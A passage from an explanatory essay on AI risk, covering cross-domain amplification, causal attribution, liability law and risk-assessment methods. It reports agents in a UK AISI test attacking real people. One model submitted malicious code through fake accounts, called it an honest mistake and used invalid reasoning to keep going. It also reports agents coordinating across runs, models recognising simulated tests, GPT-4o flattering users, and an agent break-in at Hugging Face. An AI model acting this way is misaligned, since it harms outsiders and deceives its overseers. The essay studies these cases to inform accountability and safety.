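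| Such repairs caused the other November outages | Conjectured |

Some experts in The Straits Times' report thought hurried repairs were probably a major factor, and they may still be right about some of the outages whose causes remain vague. But several of them work for security companies, and they spoke before the FAA's explanation came out. Seven failures in a week may also look more connected than they are, because after the first few, journalists and the public notice outages they would otherwise have ignored.

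The objection that long chains of events are unlikely is weak here, because this chain is short and most of it has already happened. Software also has few physical bottlenecks. The limit is the number of people who can test a repair before installing it, and reviewers of AI-written code are overloaded in the same way.

OpenAI said that AI had found the PHP flaws before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). The Straits Times quotes Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official who now works for an investment firm, as saying that AI helps defenders more than attackers. But Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is better at exploiting flaws than at repairing them.

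Whichever of them is right, the objection doesn't account for the outages. Defenders can fix flaws before attackers exploit them and still cause harm, because the repairs may break things. A few hours without a website is usually better than a break-in, so the repairs may well be worth it. Organisations could also be more selective about which flaws they repair. Of the 100,000 flaws that researchers had publicly disclosed in 2026, attackers were known to have used only 1,363, or about 1.4%. But nobody knows in advance exactly which flaws attackers will use, and prompt repairs may be one reason the number is so low.

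The premise that nobody watches the other domain is only partly true here. The researchers who had used AI warned PHP's maintainers directly, months before the public heard, but most organisations that run PHP got no such warning. Mullin told Congress that the government would talk to companies about telling customers when a large update was coming, which would address this part of the problem without restricting AI.

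### Biology and the screening of DNA orders

Amplification could do the most harm in biology, where the evidence is also least complete. The Federation of American Scientists warns that a system that helps researchers analyse biological data may also make harmful experiments easier. Such systems are clearly useful to researchers, but their effect on people who want to do harm is much harder to measure.

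In 2025 several AI developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. This was a reasonable precaution, but failing to rule out a danger does not show that it exists. A test of what a model can explain also does not measure what a reader could do with the explanation.

Companies that make DNA to order screen their customers' requests, partly by comparing them with known dangerous sequences. This method is weaker when a dangerous order doesn't closely resemble a known sequence. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers used AI tools to design altered versions of harmful proteins on a computer, and found that screening software missed some of them. The team told the software's suppliers before publishing, and the suppliers' updated programs caught most, but not all, of the altered versions.

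This case fits the amplification argument well because the weakness was in biosecurity, while the capability came from tools that scientists mostly use to design medicines and enzymes. It also shows that people who watch both domains can find such a gap and help narrow it, as the researchers did. But the test was done on a computer and covered only one barrier. It did not show that the altered proteins would work, or that anyone could turn them into a weapon.

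| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up legitimate biological research | Observed |
| AI gives novices meaningful help towards a weapon | Tested, without a settled answer |
| AI-designed sequences can get past the screening of DNA orders | Tested, and since partly corrected |
| Somebody uses such help to cause an outbreak | Conjectured |
| The outbreak is much worse than it would have been without AI | Conjectured |

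The objection from long chains is strongest here. Biological work requires materials, equipment, practical skill and time, and each gives somebody a chance to notice or refuse. A DNA order is a good place for a check because it is a point where a plan on a computer has to become a physical object. This is a reason to improve screening even if AI turns out to matter less than people fear.

Physical bottlenecks also slow defenders. AI may help to design a vaccine in days, but people still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions of patients, while an attacker would have to succeed only once. AI helps defenders most with tasks done entirely on a computer, such as screening orders or spotting unusual patterns in hospital records, and least with tasks that depend on factories and clinics.

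Threat and vulnerability can also fall together. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of polio, where vaccination made people harder to infect and also reduced the amount of virus in circulation. If a programme halves both threat and vulnerability, the risk drops to a quarter. An assessment that counted only the protection of vaccinated people would miss a third of this reduction, for the same reason that separate assessments can miss a danger.

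### False information in a nuclear crisis

A third kind of amplification concerns information. Nuclear command has always depended on warnings that might be wrong. On 9 November 1979, screens at American command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. Officers checked satellites and radars, which showed no missiles. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm.

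AI could worsen this old weakness in two ways. First, it makes false material easy to produce. In March 2022, soon after Russia's invasion, a fake video appeared to show Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender. It was crude and few people seem to have believed it, but the technology has improved a lot since then. Second, militaries use AI to sort and interpret information for commanders, so an error or a deliberate deception could reach them in a summary that looks reliable.

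| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| False warnings reach people in nuclear command | Observed, without AI |
| People use AI to make false material aimed at an army | Observed |
| Militaries use AI to prepare information for commanders | Observed |
| False information passes through AI to leaders during a nuclear crisis | Conjectured |
| A leader uses nuclear weapons because of it | Conjectured |

Each of the three links has been observed, but they have not occurred together. The fake video was on public channels, not in a nuclear warning centre, and the warning failures of 1979 and 1983 did not involve deliberate deception. Combining them into a single story would treat evidence for the separate steps as evidence for the whole, which Sienicki and Sienicki warn against.

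Independent evidence is the most important barrier in this chain. A false alarm from a satellite system is much less dangerous if a separate radar network contradicts it. But if the same AI software interprets both sets of signals, one fault could corrupt both readings at once, as with the five banks that shared a fraud model. The commander would still see two sources agree, but their agreement would be much weaker evidence that the alarm was real.

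AI could do harm this way without anybody giving it control of a weapon. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement covers the final decision, but the person making it still has to rely on other people or systems for information. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that systems close to nuclear decisions, as well as those that control weapons, be subject to independent review, records of what the software did, and tests of how people use it.

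Physical bottlenecks offer less protection here than in biology, because a deception needs no laboratory and the weapons already exist. The number of steps required still offers some protection. A leader would have to believe the false information, find nothing that contradicted it, and decide that waiting was more dangerous than acting. In 1983, Petrov's doubts stopped a false alarm from going further, partly because the system reported only a handful of missiles and he expected a real attack to be much larger. A deliberate deception would presumably avoid such an obvious clue.

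Defenders can use AI as well, for example to recognise a fake recording or notice that one sensor's readings don't match the others. These uses help only if leaders have time to wait for the answer. The Federation of American Scientists credits hotlines and early-warning protocols with making misunderstandings less dangerous during the Cold War. These measures worked largely by giving each side a way to check before it acted. A state whose missiles can survive a first strike, such as those on submarines at sea, can also wait to see whether a reported attack is real, so even a convincing false warning need not force a decision within minutes.

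## Who or what caused it

One official said the NSA's outage in November 2026 followed fixes for software flaws that AI had found. Even if he is right, it is unclear who should be held responsible. The candidates include the programmers who wrote the flawed code, the researchers whose reports made the fixes urgent, and the staff who installed the fixes.

The claim that AI failures are harder to attribute than earlier ones combines three questions: what caused the harm, whether investigators can identify the cause, and who is accountable for the harm. The Federation of American Scientists does not separate these questions when it describes outcomes that are hard to attribute to a "component or actor". A component can cause harm, but only a person or an organisation can be held legally liable for it.

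It can be clear what failed, or who is liable, without it being clear who or what caused the failure. In the earlier example of the power station, the failed component was known but the intruder was not. Similarly, if a guard dog bites a visitor, its owner may have to pay compensation even though nobody knows what provoked the dog.

### When removing one cause changes nothing

Lawyers and engineers usually start with the "but for" test, under which an event caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The replacement test is a version of the "but for" test. Both work poorly when there are more causes than were needed to produce the harm.

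Suppose an agent may delete old customer records only if at least two of three AI models approve. All three wrongly approve the deletion of records that the company still needs. If any one of them had refused, the other two approvals would still have been enough. Under the "but for" test, then, no single model caused the loss, even though the records were deleted because the models approved. The two rotten levees raised the same difficulty. Correcting all three models at once shows that their errors caused the loss, but not how much each model contributed.

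The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a different test, which *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares with Halpern's own definition. Under Wright's test, an event is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the result. Any two of the three approvals were enough for the deletion, and one alone was not, so all three were causes.

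Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, attach a number to each cause. They look for the smallest number of other facts, *k*, that would have to change before the harm depended on the event in question. The event's degree of responsibility is then

1 / (1 + *k*)

An event that was not a cause has a degree of responsibility of zero. In the deletion example, one other model would have to refuse before a given model's approval became decisive, so *k* is 1 and each model's degree of responsibility is one half. If the company had required all three approvals, each model could have stopped the deletion alone and would have a degree of 1.

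Chockler and Halpern use an election as an example. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one more switch could change the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility for the win is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1. In general, if *n* people vote for the candidate and *m* votes are enough to win, each of them has a degree of 1/(*n* − *m* + 1).

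These numbers add up to 1.5 for the three models and to 6 for the close election, so they are not shares of a whole, and a court could not use them to divide up damages. They also fall as a company adds approvers. If ten models could vote, any two approvals were enough and all ten approved, each would have a degree of one ninth. The company would be no safer, since more pairs of models could approve a bad deletion.

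The result can also depend on how an investigator describes the events. Suppose two agents try to delete the same file, and one does so a moment before the other. If the faster agent had not acted, the slower one would have deleted the file. Chockler and Halpern's method correctly identifies the faster agent as the only cause, but assigns it a degree of responsibility of either 1 or 1/2, depending on whether the investigator may imagine the slower agent trying and failing for no reason.

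There is some evidence that Chockler and Halpern's measure matches how people judge responsibility. The review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment in which people judged the members of a group that had failed at a counting task. The measure predicted these judgements better than a simple "but for" test.

Responsibility in this sense does not depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define blame as the degree of responsibility that a decision-maker should expect before acting. If ten marksmen fire and only one has a live bullet, that marksman has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. But if none of them knows who has the live bullet, each has a blame of 1/10.

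For one of the three models, suppose the chance that both others will approve is 50%, that exactly one will is 30%, and that neither will is 20%. Its approval would have a degree of one half, 1 or zero in these cases. If the deletion is certain to be harmful, its blame is

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.55

If there is only a 10% chance that the company still needs the records, its blame drops to 0.055. An investigator can also calculate blame from what the decision-maker *should* have known. A doctor who had never heard of a drug's side effects might have zero blame based on what they knew, but a high degree of blame based on what was in the textbooks. These definitions leave out intentions and alternatives, as Chockler and Halpern acknowledge, so they can't show that anyone is morally guilty. They also work only if someone can establish what happened.

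### Naming the agent and the step

Teams of AI agents usually leave a log of every message and action. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI model could read such a log and identify the agent and the step responsible for a failure. The test used failures from 127 teams of agents answering questions that required web searches, reading files and similar work.

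Three experts first worked out the correct answers. For each failure, they looked for a decisive error, a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If there were several, they chose the earliest. This gives every failure one culprit, but the choice can be arbitrary. For example, if three models approved a deletion one after another, the order in which they voted could determine which of them to name.

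The experts spent about 84 hours on 184 failures, or nearly half an hour on each, and were unsure about 15 to 30% of their own answers before discussing them. The AI did much worse:

| | Best method | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the agent | 53.5% | about 21% |
| Naming the step | 14.2% | about 12% |

Reading the whole log at once worked best for finding the agent that caused the failure, and reading it one step at a time worked best for finding the step that caused it. On the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, every method almost always failed to identify the step.

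The results were more useful when Zhang and colleagues asked for less precision. In the logs of one carefully built team of agents, the best method picked a step within five steps of the correct one 43% of the time. Every method also correctly identified which agent made decisive errors most often across that team's failures. A company can therefore find out which agent to improve even if it can't explain a particular failure.

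Most of these scores come from GPT-4o, an old model. *Abduct, Act, Predict*, published later in 2025, had a model imagine a correction and predict what would have followed. This method identified the right step about 47% of the time in the simpler logs and 29% in the harder ones. *StepFinder* (June 2026) still describes existing methods as too expensive and too inaccurate at locating the step.

Some of the answers still counted as errors may be correct. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) disputes the assumption that each failure has one correct culprit, and collects several annotators' answers and reasons. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, still defines the task as finding one agent and one step, but notes that researchers could extend the definition to chains of interacting causes. If a failure has several causes, a low score partly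 reflects the decision to define the task as finding only one.

The benchmark also tests a weak form of investigation, because the AI can only read the log. An investigator who still has the model can change something at any point in the log, rerun the model from there, and see what happens.

### A test that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well seven of them could attack a simulated network. It ran the exercise 122 times, according to its *Incident Report*. AISI gave the models internet access so that they could download tools. It had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks because it wanted to find out the most the models could do.

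On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Within about an hour, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. They then reviewed the records and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

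XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the most serious run. Mythos 5 tried to solve the exercise by permitted means and failed. It then concluded that its target was getting software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It chose a project there without properly checking whether the project was connected to the target. The project belonged to a real developer who had nothing to do with the test.

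Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the project and used fake identities to press for its approval. When another developer warned that the code was malicious, the model called the problem an honest mistake, pretended to correct it and tried to add the code again. Nobody approved the change, and Mythos 5 kept trying until it used up its text allowance.

One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Agents in later runs found and used these. Their actions had causes outside their own logs, so an investigator who read one log at a time could have missed the connection.

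AISI found no resulting harm, but warned that several attempts had come close to success and that the main obstacle had been human vigilance. Its list of contributing causes is unusually frank about its own part:

- The exercise was hard, and in some runs faulty instructions ruled out the intended solution.
- AISI had left internet access open and had not reconsidered this quickly enough as models improved.
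- Nobody was monitoring the agents' actions as they happened.
- Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because AISI had assumed that well-trained models would not need telling.

The programmer Simon Willison wrote that the open internet and missing filters made the attacks "entirely unsurprising". Anthropic also focused on testing in its first statement, and called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes the statement.

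The set-up can't be the whole explanation, though. Some agents attacked outsiders even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the exercise as intended, and most of the 122 runs went as planned under the same open conditions. Restricting internet access would have prevented the attacks, and a more cautious model probably would have too. The open access and the model's lack of caution were each decisive, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. By the replacement test, this was a discrete failure, caused by both the model and the set-up.

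### Replaying the run with changed facts

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If this mistaken belief caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the model. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026).

On a long task, software regularly condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added facts to it, for example that the project's maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another program imitated the internet's responses, so nothing the model did could reach anyone. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm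 a real person and whether the exercise allowed it.

| Added to the summary | Mythos 5's behaviour |
|---|---|
| About 4 facts | When asked, it usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it kept attacking |
| 16 facts | It attacked in every run observed |
| 16 facts and an instruction not to attack | It attacked in 3 of 25 runs |

Missing information about the target therefore doesn't explain the attack. The instruction seems to have caused the drop in the attack rate from 100% to 12%, although the researchers tested it only together with the 16 facts. This makes AISI's failure to give any such instruction look more important.

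Like Mythos 5, five of the six other models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, this gap between the models' answers and their actions was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs that led to an attack included any explicit thought about harm to real people in the model's written reasoning. Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated more often than the other models did. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI from instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion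 that allowed the attack to continue. Under Chockler and Halpern's definition, an investigator would assign the model little blame based on its stated beliefs, but much more based on the conclusions that its evidence supported.

A replay is better evidence of what a model would do than of why it would do it. The replays were simulations, and a model that notices this may behave differently. The researchers excluded GPT-6 Astra from these experiments because it recognised the simulation too often. Claude Opus 5.5 produced no attacks to analyse, but it also showed more awareness that someone might be testing its alignment. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped its newer models behave well, while AISI can't rule out that they did so because they recognised a test.

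Despite these limits, the investigation is strong evidence that AI failures are not always harder to trace than those of other technologies. AISI had a nearly complete record of what its agents did, and could change one part of the scenario and see how the model responded. By contrast, nobody could rerun the Three Mile Island accident with a working gauge, and Mars Polar Lander sent no data during its descent.

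But this kind of evidence is available only to someone who has the records and the model. METR's investigators could not rerun the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in. Records are also easy to overlook. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search missed a batch of transcripts that contained a fourth break-in. In the AISI case, only a few researchers at the institute and Anthropic could read the transcripts without redactions. The developer whom Mythos 5 targeted could not have investigated this way. When somebody runs a downloaded model on their own computer, there may be no log.

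### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

Even a perfect reconstruction of a failure may not show who should answer for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a *responsibility gap*, in which nobody is responsible for the harm they cause. People are usually responsible for a machine only if they can know and control what it will do. If a machine changes its behaviour through learning, neither its maker nor its user can fully predict it, so blaming them seems unfair. Blaming the machine instead achieves nothing.

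This argument is strongest for the first failure of its kind. No one could have predicted that Mythos 5 would choose that particular project, and AISI wrote that it had not expected agents to direct their actions at real people. But a person can be responsible for a foreseeable kind of harm without predicting the details. After July 2026, anyone who gives such agents open internet access has been warned that they may act against real people. The gap therefore narrows with experience, though developers may widen it again by releasing models that behave in new ways.

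Other cases have too many candidates. The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the *problem of many hands* in 1980. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible. An AI workflow can have the same problem when one company trains a model, another adapts it, a third connects it to a payment system and a clerk approves the results. Thompson still wanted people to judge each official by what that official had contributed and could have known, rather than blame only the person at the top or only the organisation as a whole.

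The most visible person can also get the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it. An older example is the official inquiry into the USS Vincennes, which concentrated on the captain and ignored the developer of the ship's combat system.

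A fatal crash in Arizona shows why such cases are hard to judge. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but failed to recognise that she was crossing the car's path. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking away from the road. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

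Uber's driver had failed at her job, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But federal investigators criticised the company for supervising its drivers badly and doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention when they monitor automation. Either better software or a more attentive driver would probably have prevented the death, but only the driver received a criminal sentence.

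### Liability without a culprit

One reply to all three problems is that the law doesn't always need a guilty individual. Employers often have to pay for harm their employees do at work. Manufacturers can be liable for a dangerous product even if nobody in the factory was careless.

After a ferry capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987, prosecutors charged the company that owned it with manslaughter. The trial collapsed in 1990 because English law required them to show that at least one very senior person was personally guilty, and they could not, since the fault lay in how many people's decisions combined. The case exposed this weakness in the law and helped lead to a remedy. Since 2008, British courts have been able to convict an organisation of corporate manslaughter if a gross failure in how it managed its activities caused a death. Senior managers must have played a substantial part in the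 failure, but prosecutors no longer have to prove that any one of them was personally guilty.

A Canadian tribunal applied similar reasoning to AI in a small case in February 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had given a grieving passenger wrong information about discounted fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay, without having to establish why the chatbot had made the mistake.

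Holding organisations liable solves only part of the problem. It compensates victims and gives companies a reason to be careful, but an organisation can go bankrupt or have legal immunity. The problem of many hands also returns when several organisations share a workflow, because each can blame the others.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive deals with some of these difficulties. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and explicitly covers software, including AI. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive also makes the defect and its link to the damage easier to prove in complex cases.

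Suppose one company's insulin pump runs another company's AI model and gives a patient a dangerous dose. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If the technology is so complex that the patient still faces excessive difficulty proving a defect or the causal link, the patient only has to show that whichever is in question is likely, and the court must then presume it. The same applies if both are in question. The companies can try to rebut the presumption. If both companies are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either one, and the companies must settle their shares between themselves.

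Under the directive, courts must also consider how a product may change through learning and how it can be expected to interact with other products. A device could therefore be defective even if every part met its own specification. This directly addresses some system-level failures, although courts have not yet shown how they will apply it.

The law's main limit is the kind of harm it covers. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses, and companies can't claim at all. It would not help customers whose banks wrongly blocked their wages, or a company like Hugging Face that had its systems broken into by another company's agents. People who suffer discrimination or a loss of privacy would also have to rely on other laws.

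A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled part of this gap. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to help victims who claimed that someone was at fault. Under certain conditions, courts could have presumed that a company's breach of a duty of care caused the AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Such claims now depend mainly on national rules, under which it may still be difficult to prove how a fault led to an output.

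California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. The case tests whether existing law can hold a developer responsible for an attack by its agents that nobody told them to carry out. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot".

If a court accepts this argument, it can focus on what OpenAI should have expected when it started the test, without deciding which of roughly 700 agents did the most damage. METR's reconstruction may help the court judge this. But a lawsuit is only an allegation, and the best reply to Matthias would be a judgment that holds a developer responsible for behaviour it did not predict.

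### The school in Minab

All three questions remain unanswered about a strike on a school in Iran. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven, an AI-enabled military system made by Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

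The parties' accounts differ in what they address:

- **US officials**, speaking through press reports, have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.
- **The Pentagon** had not released its findings by 26 November.
- **Palantir** says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India.
- **Anthropic's** Claude reportedly ran inside Maven at the time. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human being makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

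Most of these statements could be true together. If the intelligence was out of date, software could have processed it correctly and still produced a terrible recommendation. Current intelligence might have saved the school, and so might an officer who acted on a warning. If so, each failure was a decisive cause, and evidence of one would not excuse the other. Whether the AI was a cause depends on facts that nobody has published, such as whether the system suggested the target and whether people would have chosen it anyway.

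It is also unclear whether complexity prevents an answer. A system that helps select targets may well keep records of what it displayed and who approved each strike. If so, military investigators could be in a position like AISI's, while the public and the families know almost nothing. If the records are incomplete, even the Pentagon may find it hard to establish the cause.

Amodei's statement about the final decision doesn't establish how much judgment that decision involved. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average, but many people can work at once, so this doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school. Punishing an officer alone would be a clear case of a moral crumple zone if that officer had very little time and a confident recommendation, but not if the officer had time and disregarded a specific warning.

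In principle, there is no responsibility gap, because under international law a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whatever software they use. American law lets people sue the government for negligence, but not for harm that arises from combat in wartime or happens in a foreign country. Even with a complete account of the strike, the families might therefore have no American court where they could seek compensation.

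## Whether to assess risk by model, by domain or by whole system

Risk assessors have to decide what to examine before any harm has happened. They can test a model alone, ask specialists how much it adds to the danger in one domain, such as biosecurity, or study the whole workflow of people and software around it. The best choice depends on which failures they expect. For example, testing the agent, the clerk and the bank's software separately would not have revealed the split invoices.

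### Present practice

Large AI developers mostly test each model for dangerous capabilities in a few domains. Their published frameworks set out which capabilities they look for and which results trigger additional safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, tracked biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.

The European Union's Code of Practice, which helps developers of the most advanced models comply with the AI Act, has a similar list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers that sign the Code must also look for other systemic risks and model how each could lead to harm. But Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that the Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that experts don't agree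 on which methods qualify.

California's SB 53 adds a threshold of harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one in which an advanced model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
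- The model carries out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

Testing models by domain works well for capabilities that are dangerous in almost any setting. A developer can run the tests once, before the model reaches millions of users. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, reports that leading models have outperformed PhD-level experts in helping to develop virology lab protocols. Such results give developers a reason to add safeguards before anyone knows which workflows their models will be used in.

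These tests find only what the testers look for and manage to provoke. In April 2025 OpenAI's tests reportedly missed that GPT-4o had become so eager to please that it affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. The fault was in a single component but fell outside the usual domains. Casper and Mindermann also cite a study of a ChatGPT discussion forum, where comments about emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before the mainstream press reported the problem. Watching how people use a model can therefore reveal harms that testers did not anticipate.

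SB 53 has a different gap, because its definition assumes a discrete event. A hundred incidents that each caused $50 million in damage would cost $5 billion in total, but none would reach the threshold, so the definition largely excludes accumulative risk. It also excludes a fraud model that blocks wages at five banks, because that involves no weapon, crime or escape from control. Lawmakers had a practical reason to define risk this way, since a company can apply a threshold for one incident more easily than a threshold for slow damage to society.

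### The dispute over model properties

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that developers expect too much from testing and training models. Their argument mainly concerns misuse and has three premises:

1. Whether an output is harmful often depends on what somebody does with it.
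2. The model doesn't know what that will be, and an attacker can withhold the relevant facts.
3. A model can therefore prevent such misuse only by refusing many harmless requests too.

They conclude that most defences against misuse should be outside the model. They also think testers should stop trying to establish whether people can misuse a model, because they always can, and should instead warn early of what attackers will soon be able to do. Outsiders should lead this work, since a developer has little reason to look for a danger that it can't remove.

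The legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that safety measures sometimes make sense at the level of the model and sometimes at the level of the system or its setting. He considers blanket statements that exclude either one unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions and don't regard work on models as useless, so the two sides differ mainly over how much the exceptions matter.

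Phishing is an example of harm that depends on use. A phishing email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model never sees, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would also have to refuse ordinary ones. An email scanner can examine the attachment. The example of sexual images of children supports O'Keefe's position, because they are harmful however they are used, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that models should refuse to make them.

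The claim that a model lacks context is true when it sees only what the user writes. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes to fix this with software that sorts each answer into a risk category and then checks whether the user may receive it. The check would rely on hard-to-fake evidence, such as a confirmed position at a research institute, so a verified virologist could get an answer that an unverified user could not. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion, because the safeguard is outside the model.

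But no company can check users in this way once they run a downloaded model on their own computers. According to Casper and Mindermann, careful filtering of the training data is currently the hardest safeguard to remove from such a model. Filtering changes the model itself, so downloadable models are another strong case for O'Keefe's position.

The premise about refusals doesn't account for how much people lose when a model refuses. Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed intimate images made without consent as an exception to their rule, but a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person shown has consented, so it can prevent the harm only by refusing all intimate images. They still think this is worthwhile, because people lose much less from it than from a ban on writing emails. A model can therefore be the right place for a safeguard even when it lacks context, as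 the images Grok produced on X show.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a weaker claim about accidents. An assessor can find out what matters in an accident by changing either the model or its surroundings while keeping the other fixed. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Claude Mythos 5 caused severe harm far more often than Claude Opus 5, so much of the risk came from the model. The Hugging Face break-in depended heavily on the surroundings, because properly isolated agents could not have organised it.

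One of the essay's examples has also become less convincing. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that models gave would-be bioterrorists information already on the internet, and that the difficult steps were obtaining materials and working in a laboratory. Those steps are still difficult, but a model that outperforms experts on lab protocols may help with some of them.

### Finding hazards in a payment workflow

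Assessors can study a whole workflow with methods from older industries. One is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), Nancy Leveson's method for applying her view that accidents come from inadequate control. The company with the payments agent can illustrate STPA's four steps. The agent releases payments, a clerk must approve any payment above $10,000, and the bank rejects payments with long reference numbers.

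1. The analysts decide which losses matter and which conditions could lead to them. Here the loss is money paid by mistake, and the dangerous condition is that a large invoice goes through without a person's approval.
2. They draw a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back. The finance manager sets the agent's rules, the agent instructs the bank, and the bank returns error messages. The clerk sees payments above $10,000 but not the invoices behind them.
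3. They take each instruction in the diagram and consider four ways in which it could be dangerous.
4. They work out why somebody, or some piece of software, might act in that way.

For the agent's instruction to pay, the third step might produce this list:

| How the instruction could be dangerous | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent fails to give it | A supplier goes unpaid and stops deliveries |
| The agent gives it when it shouldn't | Part of a large invoice goes out without approval |
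| The agent gives it at the wrong time | The money leaves before the clerk has answered |
| The agent stops too soon or continues too long | Monthly payments continue after a contract ends |

The unapproved part-payment leads the analysts to the split invoices. When they ask why the agent might pay in parts, they find that the bank's error messages encourage this and that the clerk has no way to notice. The company can then apply the $10,000 limit to invoices instead of payments. The main advantage of STPA here is that the analysts don't need to imagine a broken component. But the example makes the method look better than it is, because anyone who already knows about the split invoices knows what to look for.

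Analysts can apply the same steps to an AI developer. The diagram would include its managers, safety staff and contractors as well as the model and the software that monitors it. Before the four break-ins during its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic believed that its contractor's machines had no internet access. Analysts drawing the diagram would have had to write down how Anthropic would find out if this belief was wrong, and might have noticed that it had no reliable way of finding out.

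STPA requires people who know how the work is really done, including someone from the bank. It also doesn't estimate probabilities, so it can produce a long list of hazards without showing which ones deserve attention. General-purpose agents make the third step especially hard. An agent with a browser and an email account could mislead the clerk or open an account at another bank, and nobody can list everything it might do. The company can make the analysis easier by giving the agent fewer tools.

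### Estimating how often they happen

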